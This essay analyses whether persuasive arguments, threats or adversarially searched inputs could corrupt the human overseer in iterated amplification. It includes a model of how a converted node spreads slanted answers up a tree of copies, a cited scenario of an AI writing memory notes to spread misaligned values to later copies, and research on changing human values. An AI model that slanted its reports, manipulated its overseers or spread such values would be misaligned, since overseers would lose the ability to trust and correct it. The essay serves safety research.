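# Can persuasive arguments change a human overseer's values in iterated amplification?

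## What does iterated amplification ask of the human overseer?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do work that no single person could do or check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was then at OpenAI, developed it from about 2016. The system learns by copying how a trusted person, called the overseer, answers questions, and many copies of the system then work together on questions too large for one. The system also copies the overseer's judgement about what matters, so the method depends heavily on the overseer. Whether it can safely do so is partly a question of psychology, because something the overseer reads might change what they care about.

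A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a person can't judge the work by looking at it and the results take years to come in. For such tasks, developers tend to use a proxy they can measure. One proxy the paper discusses is users' reported satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating the users. Amplification tries to use the overseer's own judgement instead, extended to larger problems.

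### The training loop

Iterated amplification involves a human overseer, H, and a model, X. At first X answers at random, so H works more or less alone and answers questions of modest size. X trains on those answers until it can reproduce the simple ones. In the next step, amplification, H takes on harder questions with several copies of X as assistants. H asks one copy a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. In the distillation step, X trains to produce the group's final answer directly, without the consultation. X is now slightly better, so H has slightly better assistants, and the cycle starts again.

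Training requires more answers than a person can quickly provide, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model on records of H's sessions to predict what H would ask and conclude. This predictor generates the data from which X learns, so X is soon learning from a model's estimate of the overseer's judgement. The predictor needs constant updating because the assistants keep improving and returning kinds of answers that H has not seen before.

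The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, and nothing outside the loop defines it. Combining subanswers, in the paper's words, "usually involves both facts and value judgments". The designers never write H's values down, and want X to learn them in the same process that makes it competent.

### The tree of copies

The exemplar is the person whose answers the system copies. The function *f*₀ is the exemplar's own way of turning questions into answers. Then *f*₁ is how the exemplar would answer with assistants who answer as *f*₀ does, *f*₂ is the same with assistants at the level of *f*₁, and so on. Christiano calls the limit of this series HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of humans consulting each other, and notes that training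 would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. The definition picks out a single system only if the questions get smaller further down the tree, until somebody can answer without help. Otherwise several different trees can satisfy it.

A philosopher's thought experiment makes the tree easier to picture. A researcher enters a locked wing of a building, which has a library, a computer and a set of pneumatic tubes. A question arrives by tube, and the researcher can work on it for a few hours. The researcher can also send questions out through the other tubes, and each gets an immediate reply. For every question sent out, the building copies the wing with the researcher inside, and runs the copy so fast that hours in the copy take no time in the original. Each copy can send out questions in the same way. People in the lobby see the researcher come straight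 back out with an answer that may have taken many careers' worth of work. Each copy working on one question is a node of the tree.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how such a tree might handle the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The top node divides the question among copies. One compares how useful the designs would be, another compares their total cost, and another looks for risks. The copy comparing costs splits its question into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs, and how to weigh costs now against costs decades away. The copy that receives this last piece considers interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much weight people give to later years just because they are later.

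An example with invented figures shows how answers pass back up. Suppose design B costs 300 million more to build than design A but saves 12 million a year in upkeep for sixty years. The copy at the bottom chooses to discount future costs at 2 per cent a year and passes that rate up to the cost copy. The cost copy calculates that the savings are worth about 417 million today and reports that B is cheaper. The top node weighs this against usefulness and risk, and recommends B. At 5 per cent, the savings would have been worth only about 227 million, and A would have been cheaper. The choice of rate was partly a judgement about values, and it determined which design was cheaper. The top node may never see that judgement, which was made two levels down, because it only needs to read "B is cheaper".

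### From toy puzzles to the present

The transit question was an illustration. The 2018 experiments used five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a person. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm for each puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. These results are encouraging about the stability of the loop, but they provide no evidence about whether a human overseer's values would stay stable, because the algorithm has no values. In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

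By 2026 the scheme looks more like an ancestor than a live programme, though the evidence for that is thin. Much of the argument about it took place on the forum LessWrong, and the log of posts filed under LessWrong's *Humans consulting HCH* gained only a handful of entries between 2023 and mid-2025. A log like that misses work that continues under other names, and some does. When a forum user proposed a new oversight scheme in 2025, Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, pointed to a Google DeepMind paper on technical alignment that discusses "amplified oversight" in general and debate in particular. (In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.)

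Weak-to-strong generalization, a related field, studies how a strong model learns from supervisors weaker than itself. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding, Che and colleagues (2025) train several weak models on human-level data and combine their outputs token by token to supervise a stronger one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) examines how to choose a weak supervisor given what the stronger model inherits from it, which is at least related to the problem of choosing an exemplar. The supervisors in *EnsemW2S* may give wrong answers, but no one is trying to change their minds through argument.

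### The claim about values

The case for trusting the finished system is roughly that it will share our values if the exemplar does. The first model answers as the exemplar would, so it shares the exemplar's values. An exemplar with trustworthy assistants gives trustworthy answers to harder questions, so the next model shares those values too, and so does each model after it. Hubinger likewise thinks that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on the specific humans in it and the policy they follow. The hope is that a tree made entirely of people, whose conduct the designers control, can be made safe.

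This argument has the form of a proof by induction, and it could fail at the step from one round to the next. That step depends on the exemplar still having the values the designers checked after reading what the assistants sent back. This is easy to believe in the first round, because the exemplar has read little besides the question. Many rounds later, a node may be reading the product of thousands of other nodes' work, on subjects that no human has thought about for long.

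Faithful copying is no protection here. If the real exemplar would give in to a certain argument, an accurate copy will give in to it too. (Whether training produces an accurate copy in the first place is a separate worry, known as inner alignment. For the question about persuasion, suppose that it does.)

The larger the tree, the more reliably the overseer must resist having their values changed. A tree in which every node consults ten others, down to five levels below the top, has 111,111 nodes. If each node had an independent one-in-a-million chance of encountering something that changed its values, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 10 per cent. This is a crude estimate of the risk, because copies of one person share the same weaknesses, so their failures are unlikely to be independent, and a single bad node far down may not affect the final answer. Still, a level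 of reliability that would be remarkable in one person might be inadequate in a very large tree.

Christiano and colleagues say that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than a team of humans, partly because there is no need to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This advantage lasts only as long as the copies have the same preferences as one another.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes one common picture, in which the overseer is a person who spends between fifteen minutes and a day on each input and whose main qualification is trying to be helpful. Even on this picture, the overseer has to split tasks in a helpful way. Saunders gives the example of dividing "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The resulting action is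 optimised for an approximate model of the user, and the model may be wrong, so Saunders would not call this split corrigible, even though it looks sensible. A corrigible system is honest and cooperative towards the people it serves and lets them correct it.

In practice, the exemplar might well be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers. A group with its own rules may be harder to sway than one person, or may just be swayed differently. In either case, the induction depends on the group meeting the same requirement.

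### Values, goals and opinions

For any of this to be testable, "values" needs a fairly narrow meaning. A person's values are what they ultimately care about, such as the people of a city living well, including those not yet born. Goals are what they adopt as a means, such as getting design B built. Opinions are their views on particular matters, such as whether trams are better than buses. A node's job is to change its opinions in light of subanswers, so a node that never did would be useless. Its goals should also change when the facts do, but the induction depends only on its values.

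But steady values may not be enough. A commenter on the research-building thought experiment objected that HCH could keep the exemplar's values but not their goals, because goals depend on resources and HCH has vastly more resources than the exemplar. Someone who would never do a certain thing might do it if they had a trillion dollars. An exemplar who would never mislead colleagues might, as an enormous tree of copies, see a strong reason to mislead them for their own good.

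In the commenter's extreme case, someone asks for the capital of France, but the exemplar knows that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it. A system with the exemplar's values intact outputs 42.

The thought experiment's proposer replied that the first such system need only be a meek research assistant that works on whatever question it gets, even a badly chosen one, and helps people build something better. The commenter was unpersuaded, and the commenter's objection seems right, within limits. The reason for trusting the system was that it imitates a trusted person. A meek version would, in some cases, have to act differently from that person, and in those cases the reason no longer applies. Perhaps one could choose an exemplar who really would stick to the task, but then that person's deference would have to survive the reading. The commenter also argued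 that no exemplar shares all of our values to begin with, so even one whose values never changed would preserve only an approximation of ours.

Persuasion could change an overseer partway through. Saunders describes an "attack" as an input that corrupts an overseer, who then tries to sabotage the system. Possible attacks include a misleading philosophical argument and blackmail. Sabotage is a little too strong for a working definition, because a node can do harm by slanting an answer. Here, corruption means a change, caused by something a node has read, that makes the node stop answering in good faith.

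The copy that set the discount rate might now report 5 per cent where it would once have reported 2. It may have found that interest rates are higher than it thought, in which case its opinion has changed and the tree is working as intended. Or it may have read an argument for caring less about later generations, been persuaded, and reported the new rate with its reasons. In that case its values have changed and the induction has failed at that node, but the node is not corrupt by this definition, and whether anything has gone wrong depends on how good the argument was. Or, once persuaded, it may want design A built and report whatever rate will bring that about. The copy is corrupt only in this last case. It sends the same number up the tree in all three cases, and a corrupt copy has a motive to attach an innocent explanation.

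## How could one argument turn part of the system against its purpose?

A corrupt copy near the bottom of the transit tree can affect the final recommendation only through the answer it sends up. But in that answer it could report a convenient discount rate, leave out a risk it had found, or present weak evidence as strong, and the copy above may well not notice.

The philosopher who proposed the research-building thought experiment described this danger in February 2022. The philosopher calls an input an "adversarial question" if it corrupts a node by making it revise its goals. The input doesn't have to be a question, and could be the output of a program the node has run. Once its goals have changed, the node can manipulate the nodes above it by choosing what to pass back. The people in the lobby then get an answer that depends partly on nodes that no longer share their aims, and they can't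 tell which parts of the answer are affected.

The philosopher compares this to a known weakness of image classifiers. Suppose a model learns to find bone tumours in X-rays from a single hospital, whose machine gives images a faint tint. The model may learn to use some detail of the colouring and then, at another hospital, pass every patient as healthy. Anyone who knew about the colour cue could also alter images to get whatever diagnosis they wanted. Similarly, people have formed their habits of judgement on the questions that come up in lives with limited time for thinking. A very large tree would go far beyond those questions, so the exemplar's good record might be weak evidence of how the exemplar would behave there.

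### Arguments, threats and strange strings

Of the three classes of adversarial question the philosopher discusses, only ideological arguments have a historical record. In the last century, books and speeches persuaded many people to give up what they had been living for and take on demanding new goals. The most influential ideologies also included instructions to recruit others and obstruct rival ideas, and political parties, armies and states formed around them. The philosopher treats this as proof that ordinary language can convert some people, whether or not the arguments are sound.

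It is hard to know how much of that the arguments caused. People who joined mass movements usually met the ideas together with friends, grievances and rewards, none of which would reach a researcher alone in a locked wing. But the instruction to recruit and obstruct would carry over to the tree. The copy looking for risks in the transit designs might read a powerful case that large public works exist to entrench the officials who run them, and that anyone who sees this has a duty to stop them. If the copy is converted, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of tunnelling under design B, and to include a few lines about the officials to try to win over the copy that reads its answer.

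The philosopher doubts that ideology is an intractable problem, mainly because the designers can choose an exemplar who is hard to sway and record that person in a serious frame of mind.

The philosopher worried more about credible threats. A node might check its work with an automated theorem prover and get back a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of it up to this moment and torture them forever unless it answers in a certain way. Even a calm and intelligent person who could find no error in the proof might comply. Nobody has yet come across such a proof, so the concern depends on the possibility that one exists. Unlike persuasion, a threat could stop the node from answering in good faith without changing what it cares about.

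The remaining class covers anything an unconstrained search through possible inputs might find. It includes ideas no human has had, and meaningless strings that might affect a reader the way flashing lights affect someone with epilepsy. The philosopher thinks many such inputs probably exist, because the brain did not evolve to be secure.

Such strings may exist, but the chance of meeting one matters more. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 280 characters, nearly all of them gibberish. A tree that had read a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10²⁷. Unless the dangerous strings are fairly common, reading at random would never find one, so something would have to search for them.

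### Why an adversary makes it worse

Someone might lose their old convictions by reading random books from a library, or by reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert them. The philosopher points out that, for the same number of books, the recommended ones are much more likely to change the reader's convictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that one book in a million would convert a particular reader. Reading a hundred random books would then carry about a one in ten thousand chance of conversion. But an adversary who could test a million random books on an accurate copy of the reader would more likely than not find one that worked, and would then need to give the reader only that book. Iterated amplification produces copies of this kind, so an adversary who obtained the model could test arguments on it in the same way.

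An adversary could arise inside the tree if a node ran a powerful search program whose results happened to steer whoever read them. One could also come from outside. A commenter on the philosopher's essay suggested that a rival AI system might search for an innocent-looking message that would lead a node deep in the tree to write an adversarial question itself. The philosopher replied that no adversary with AI assistance had access to the tree yet in the world the essay imagined. That was easier to assume in early 2022, before capable language models came into general use.

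The philosopher takes Christiano to expect that the designers' efforts will win out as the tree grows, because deliberate protections use computing power more efficiently than accidental dangers do. This is a good argument about books taken at random, but it is less reassuring about an adversary, who also uses computing power deliberately.

A node that has already changed its values is an adversary too, if the new values give it a reason to spread them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how this could happen in an AI system with long-term memory. The system usually behaves well, but occasionally it decides that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems, and it writes a note in its memory to make later copies care about this as well. Those copies then have a reason to write more notes, and an attitude that was rare at first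 becomes common. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. A tree of copies would not need long-term memory for this, because the answers passing between nodes could spread the attitude instead.

The memory scenario also shows why testing beforehand might miss the problem. Auditors may not have the resources to recreate the long series of changes that leads up to it. In a tree, auditors who examined single copies on single questions would learn how often fresh material converts a copy, but little about what a copy does after reading an answer that has already passed through six others.

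### Patterns that need no adversary

Another LessWrong writer thought the comparison with fooled image classifiers was misleading. Inputs that fool a classifier are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely matter unless somebody is looking for them. This writer had earlier proposed thinking about the tree in terms of attractors, an idea from the study of systems that change step by step. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so the bottom is an attractor. In the tree, an attractor is a small fraction of all possible messages, and a person who reads a message in that set writes another message that is also in it.

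The writer's running example is very sad text. If reading it makes the exemplar write more of it, the sadness can spread from copy to copy. Another example is an endless loop in which a copy asked about malaria vaccines asks the next copy about malaria drugs, and that copy asks the next about vaccines. An attractor can also be harmless or even good, since careful answers might encourage more careful answers.

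The definition fits questions passed down the tree quite well. Before any replies arrive, each copy's first question depends only on the question it received, so the same process runs repeatedly on its own output. The definition fits answers passed up the tree less well, because what a node writes depends on its own question and on all the other answers it reads. For answers, the writer loosened the definition to a "probable attractor", a set of messages where each message leads to another in the set with high probability. If that probability is 90 per cent at each level, the pattern has a 53 per cent chance of surviving six levels, and at 99 per cent it has a 94 per cent chance. If the probability approaches certainty quickly enough from one level to the next, the pattern may never die out.

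To last, a pattern must also recover from errors in retelling, because nodes write their own answers rather than simply forwarding what they have read. A string of characters that worked only when every character was right would probably disappear at the first paraphrase, even if it had overwhelmed the person who read it. A grievance or a sense of emergency can survive a clumsy retelling because the next reader fills in what is missing. The writer therefore expected the strongest attractors to look like intensified forms of ordinary human nature.

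The writer offered some guesses and labeled them pure speculation. A way of framing a problem might keep reinforcing itself. A node might find a convincing case that everyone should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important not to pass on. Jokes too funny not to share and seductive conspiracy theories might also spread. Most of these are harmless in themselves. But the messages that lasted longest in the tree would do so because they suited human weaknesses, whether or not they were correct, and the answers would get worse.

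On this view, being open-minded could make things worse. Suppose the top node worries that its outlook is too narrow and asks its copies to find arguments that might transform it. The writer predicted that the node would receive many attractors instead of the truth. A wide search for arguments that change people's minds will find persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

The philosopher accepted the criticism and agreed that inputs like those that fool classifiers are less of an issue as long as the tree creates no adversaries of its own. The concern in the essay had been text that works like seizure-inducing lights, and the writer had just given reason to think such text would spread poorly.

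This concession seems correct, and it means that ideological arguments are probably the greatest worry in a tree without an adversary. The philosopher had considered them fairly manageable and worried more about threats and alien inputs. But if the danger depends on whether a pattern survives retelling by one human after another, ideologies should rank above meaningless strings, which would be lost almost at once, because people have been passing ideologies on for generations.

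### Would real researchers drift too?

A reader of the post objected that all this applies to humans anyway. If people could ever solve the alignment problem, a reliable imitation of them with more time to think should solve it too. If the imitated researchers would end up in some strange attractor, the real ones would as well, and their research would have failed anyway.

The writer agreed that an ordinary human life can have attractors of this kind, but thought the tree differed in important ways. Every node is the same person, which the writer called a psychological "monoculture". Nodes communicate through very narrow channels, whereas a person wakes up each day with their whole memory from the day before. A node is also supposed to return an answer, which nobody expects of a person's state of mind on a given day. The writer expected the monoculture to make attractors easier to fall into,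 longer-lasting and weirder.

To deal with the demand for answers, the reader suggested that the first copy ask for the most useful thoughts on alignment that a million rounds of work could produce. Each copy would then study the previous copy's thoughts and improve them. No node would have to finish anything, but one person would be handing work to themselves a million times, which gives a pattern many chances to become fixed. The reader's other suggestion, to imitate a whole research community, seems better. The writer thought that such problems had fairly obvious solutions for true imitations of people but would be harder to solve for the approximations that iterated amplification trains.

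The objection is right that it would be unfair to demand a tree with no drift, since human research has never met that standard. But a tree made of copies of one person may still drift more than a research field does. A scientist who has accepted a bad theory normally has to convince colleagues with different temperaments and blind spots, while a node that has accepted a bad argument only has to convince another copy of the same person.

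Another reader praised the writer's account of the tree's problems but thought ordinary human incompetence probably mattered more than malicious ideas. This reader argued that the tree is basically a giant bureaucracy, and that whatever makes people bad at giant bureaucracies will limit it too. That may well be true, but a badly run bureaucracy could also make persuasion more dangerous if nobody in it has time to check where a claim came from.

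### How far could one conversion spread?

A simple model with invented numbers helps show what the danger depends on. Suppose each node consults *b* others and there are *d* levels below the top. Each node on the lowest level has a chance *p* of meeting something that converts it, and a converted node has a chance *q* of converting the node above it.

The lowest level contains *b*ᵈ nodes, so the expected number of conversions there is *p* × *b*ᵈ. For one of these to reach the top, *d* nodes in a row have to give in, which happens with probability *q*ᵈ. Multiplying gives the expected number of conversions that reach the top:

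*p*(*bq*)ᵈ

Suppose each node consults five others and *p* is one in 100,000. With six levels, the lowest level has 15,625 nodes, and with twelve it has about 244 million.

| Chance *q* of converting the node above | *bq* | Expected conversions reaching the top, 6 levels | Expected conversions reaching the top, 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00000016 | 0.0000000024 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
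| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0024 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.083 | 690 |

When these numbers are small, they are close to the probability that the top node converts. Larger numbers overstate this probability because they count every route by which a conversion could arrive, and many routes can lead to the same node. The 0.60 in the table, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 42 per cent.

A deeper tree is safer when *bq* is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. Each extra level multiplies the number of nodes that might meet the argument by *b*, but it also adds one more reader who has to give in. Each round of iterated amplification in effect adds a level, so above this threshold the risk would grow with every round even if the exemplar became no easier to persuade. With five assistants per node, *q* only has to exceed 0.2 to cross the threshold.

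In the formula, *q* also matters much more than *p*. With six levels, halving *p* halves the result, but halving *q* divides it by 64. The designers would therefore gain more from an exemplar who resists arguments passed on in an assistant's answer than from making nodes less likely to come across such arguments in the first place.

An argument that reaches a second node has already persuaded the same person once, so *q* might be high. But the second node usually sees only a summary, has four other answers to compare it with, and is thinking about a different question.

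*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates the same two quantities in groups of AI agents. It distinguishes "accidental mutation", where an agent starts breaking the rules unprompted, from "contagion", where an agent continues a forbidden strategy received from elsewhere. The paper hypothesises that agents may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that reaches them as an established plan. In the model's terms, *p* would be low and *q* high. The paper also describes recovery, where an agent recognises that it has gone wrong and stops. The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out recovery.

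It is too optimistic in other ways. Nodes higher up also do their own reading, which could convert them even if no node below is corrupt. A converted node can send slanted questions down to its own assistants, and a node that asks follow-up questions about a suspicious answer gives the corrupt copy more chances to persuade it. Most importantly, the final answer may be wrong even when *q* is zero, because a node can believe a false cost reported by a corrupt node below it without being converted.

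Treating *q* as a constant is another simplification. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents adopt beliefs along an S-shaped curve, the form behind complex contagion, in which a single contact seldom persuades anyone but several together often do. Adoption also depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed and what the agent already believed. If a tree of copies behaved this way, one converted assistant among five would usually fail to persuade the node above. But five copies of one person, searching the same library, could easily find the same argument and all report it. The model assumes that conversions on the lowest level are independent, and that assumption could cause the most error in this case.

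In the same experiments, beliefs spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. Assistants in the tree never talk to one another, which should slow the spread. Once a belief was established in a population in the experiments, though, removing it was harder than preventing it would have been.

The effect of using a single exemplar is hard to estimate, but *Contagion Networks* (2026) studies a related case, in which AI evaluators judge each other's work. It proves that, in its model, three or more evaluators with diverse preferences bring contagion below the level at which it cascades. In its experiments, going from one evaluator to three reduced the measured contagion by about 69 per cent, though this comes from only four runs. If a mixed group of people lowered *q* by the same proportion, a *q* of 0.5 would become about 0.16 and *bq* would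 fall from 2.5 to 0.78, below the threshold. A *q* of 0.9 would become 0.28, leaving *bq* above the threshold at 1.4. Five copies of one exemplar would not provide this protection, even if averaging their answers removed random slips, because the same argument would work on all of them.

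## Do arguments change people's values, or only their opinions?

Nobody has measured how easily one node would convert another, so any realistic estimate has to start from evidence about people. The philosopher's examples, the ideological conversions of the last century, show that a person can adopt new goals after hearing an argument. They don't show how often this happens, or whether converts change their values or only their view of what those values require. Someone who became a revolutionary in 1917 may have always cared about the poor and come to think that a revolution would help them.

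Individual readers are a better test of whether words alone can change values than mass movements are, because some recruits to those movements also faced threats. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) mention in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* that the primatologist Jane Goodall says reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* made her a vegetarian. Ingrid Newkirk, co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, says the same about herself. Both are self-reports, though, and Goodall had already spent years among chimpanzees, so the book may have reached readers who were close to becoming vegetarians anyway.

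### How many people convert?

People remember conversions and forget the many failed attempts. Research on the Unification Church, whose followers became known as "Moonies", is useful here because it also covers people who did not join. The sociologist Eileen Barker collected questionnaires in 1978 and 1979 from 224 British members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one, according to BRIN, a British catalogue of surveys on religion. Barker also traced 1,000 people whom the church had persuaded to attend an overnight programme in 1979. Ninety per cent had no further involvement, 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members in 1981.

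Some critics of the church thought even 4 per cent was remarkable. At the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, they pointed out, about 1 per cent of the audience came forward, and those people then returned to their families and jobs, whereas the Moonies became full-time missionaries. This is a fair point, but anyone who stayed for two years had received far more than one night's persuasion. The guests had also already accepted an invitation, which most people approached by such groups never do.

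*Psychological induction into the large-group*, an American study, followed guests through the church's 21-day workshops and tested them at several points. After the first two days 71 per cent left, and 9 per cent eventually joined. The people who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who had gone. Among those who stayed, the eventual members had weaker personal ties outside the group than the people who left later, but they felt no closer to the group and believed no more of its creed.

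So a person could accept much of the doctrine and still go home without joining. This is encouraging, since it suggests that belief alone seldom leads ordinary people to change their lives drastically. The implications for a node are less clear. A node has no group to join, but it also can't reach the exemplar's friends and family, and it would have to give up very little to convert, since it would only have to slant one answer, while a new Moonie had to give up a career.

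*Action in Attitude Change* argues that attitudes change significantly only in the context of action, meaning behaviour that has real consequences for the person, especially when it is public and hard to undo. If so, solitary reading lacks something that conversion normally needs. But action may be needed only to make a conversion last, and a node's conversion needs to last just a few hours.

These percentages shouldn't go straight into the model of spreading conversions, because they describe crowds of different people, and a tree is made from copies of one person. If a node consults five others and each converted node has a 9 per cent chance of converting the node above, *bq* is 0.45, well below the threshold of 1. But most copies might join if the person copied would have joined, and hardly any would otherwise. A conversion rate measured across a population is therefore closer to the chance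 of having picked the wrong exemplar than to the chance that each copy gives in.

### Can an experiment shift what people care about?

Most experiments on persuasion measure attitudes to a particular thing, such as a policy or a product. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach wanted to change values, which are more basic. He defined an attitude as a set of beliefs about one object or situation, and a value as a desirable way to behave or a desirable state of existence. A person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and the values determine many or all of the attitudes. If values can be changed, changing one could therefore change many attitudes.

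Rokeach's method, called value self-confrontation, is meant to make people notice an inconsistency in their own thinking. In the experiments at Michigan State University, students first ranked eighteen values, including freedom, equality, happiness and wisdom, by importance. They then saw how 298 fellow students had ranked them, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and read a suggestion that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Next, they said whether they sympathised with civil rights demonstrators, and saw a table of how other students had ranked equality. Students who had joined a demonstration ranked it 5th, sympathisers who had not joined one ranked it 11th, and students without sympathy ranked it 17th. They also read that opponents of civil rights perhaps wanted freedom for themselves but did not care much about other people's.

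That was the whole treatment, and in Rokeach's second experiment its effects lasted well over a year:

| Average rise in rank of equality (18 places) | After 3 weeks | After 3–5 months | After 15–17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the message | 1.91 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| Control group | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Support for civil rights had not risen in either group at three weeks. By the later tests, it had risen much more among the students who saw the message than among the controls. We would expect this order if the value changed first and the attitudes that depended on it followed. An earlier, smaller experiment by Rokeach had weaker results. Participants valued equality more afterward, but the difference between their increase and the control group's may have been due to chance.

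In 1970 a master's student at the same university tested whether the method would work with other material. One group of students read the argument with happiness in place of freedom, so that it accused opponents of civil rights of caring only about their own happiness. They ranked equality 1.94 places higher after two weeks and 2.29 places higher after six, similar to Rokeach's results. Another group read a version that also replaced civil rights with labour unions, and their values changed no more than the control group's. The groups were small, between 27 and 52 students, but the result counts against the idea that exposing any inconsistency is enough to change people's values. The master's student suspected that the accusation of selfishness caused the change, and that it hurt far more when the subject was civil rights.

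Another of Rokeach's results looks more like conformity than argument. The message implied that students ranked freedom too high, yet they moved it up. The master's student pointed out that the table showed them their peers ranking freedom first, whereas the average student in the 1970 sample ranked it about fifth. Students could have adjusted their rankings to match what they thought their peers believed.

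Researchers in this tradition hypothesised that self-confrontation can move people only towards their own idea of who they are. A student who thinks of himself as fair can be shamed into ranking equality higher, but shaming him into ranking it lower would be much harder. The method can also change behaviour. In *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss*, people who went through it lost more weight over two months than the other participants, and the difference lasted another year. They seemed to lose more weight because they had come to value wisdom more relative to happiness.

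If the hypothesis is right, a researcher's self-image offers some protection against crude attacks. An argument that a conscientious researcher should stop caring about people would conflict with that self-image and probably fail. A more dangerous argument would be that someone who really cared about people would not give an honest answer here. This argument would appeal to the researcher's self-image, much as Rokeach's message did.

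### Values that nobody has had to defend

Rokeach's students moved towards a value that most of them already admired. It would be more worrying if arguments could lead people to give up a value they admire, and there is some evidence that this can happen.

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few reasons ready to support them. In their experiments, asking people to analyse their reasons for holding certain values changed those values, even though no one argued against them. The values did not change when the researchers supplied supporting reasons. A tree of copies would often have to analyse its reasons in the same way while doing honest work. In the transit example, a copy has to ask how much weight people should give to later years, and its view could change as a result.

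Bernard, Maio and Olson then tried a direct attack on equality, one of the most widely endorsed values, using a short text. In Opinion Science's *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio described the text as a couple of pages drawing on disputes of the time about hiring and quotas. He had expected people to hold on to equality whether or not they could justify it, and was surprised when their ratings of its importance moved by something like 30 to 50 per cent. He gave that figure from memory, and the researchers didn't check whether the change lasted. He thinks lasting change probably needs repeated experiences that challenge a value.

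*The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) reports that participants gave less ground to a message against equality if they had first thought up reasons for equality or rebutted arguments against it. Reading ready-made arguments on the question also helped, and people who both read arguments and worked out their own rebuttals resisted most. These defences worked by getting people to argue back while they read the message. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire had found the same pattern with beliefs such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day, which people gave up quickly the first time they met an attack on it.

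These findings seem to conflict with a survey that Abelson (1986) describes. The researchers asked strong supporters of capital punishment whether they had one fundamental reason for their view, and the vast majority said they did: capital punishment deterred crime. When asked whether they would still support it if they saw completely clear evidence that it did not deter crime, over 90 per cent said they would. Abelson concludes that the arguments people give for strong beliefs may be rationalisations, in which case refuting an argument would not change the belief.

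Part of the explanation may be that the survey asked people to predict their own reaction, and people like to think of themselves as steadfast. But supporters of the death penalty have also heard the case against it many times, while most people have never heard anyone argue seriously against equality. If that difference matters, the values at greatest risk are the ones that everyone around the exemplar takes for granted. Among AI researchers, "answer the question honestly" may well be one of those values.

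A large shift in ratings is also less drastic than it sounds. Maio thinks that people in these studies rearrange their priorities and rarely discard a value. In one experiment, making helpfulness and forgiveness more important to people made achievement and wealth somewhat less important, but people still cared about both. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in a value's importance, as shown by a questionnaire rating or ranking. This definition is sensible for research, but it includes changes as small as moving equality from eleventh place to ninth, which probably wouldn't make anyone hesitate to trust a person with a transit report.

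### Does a changed mind change what people do?

People can endorse an argument on a questionnaire without acting on it, so the best test of an argument is what they do afterwards when they don't know anyone is watching. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran such a test on 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In some discussion groups, students read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, could watch an eleven-minute film that included footage of factory farms, and spent fifty minutes discussing the question. The other groups did the same with the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, with names removed.

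Singer and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because ethics professors condemn meat-eating much more often than other professors do but report eating about as much meat. Singer and Cokelet were right. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity groups.

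Other results from the experiment were less impressive. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and in both conditions 90 per cent of those who used them bought meat or fish. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so this was a weak test. Students in the charity groups, who had read an essay by Singer against spending money on luxuries, were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or may have understood better what giving up luxuries would involve.

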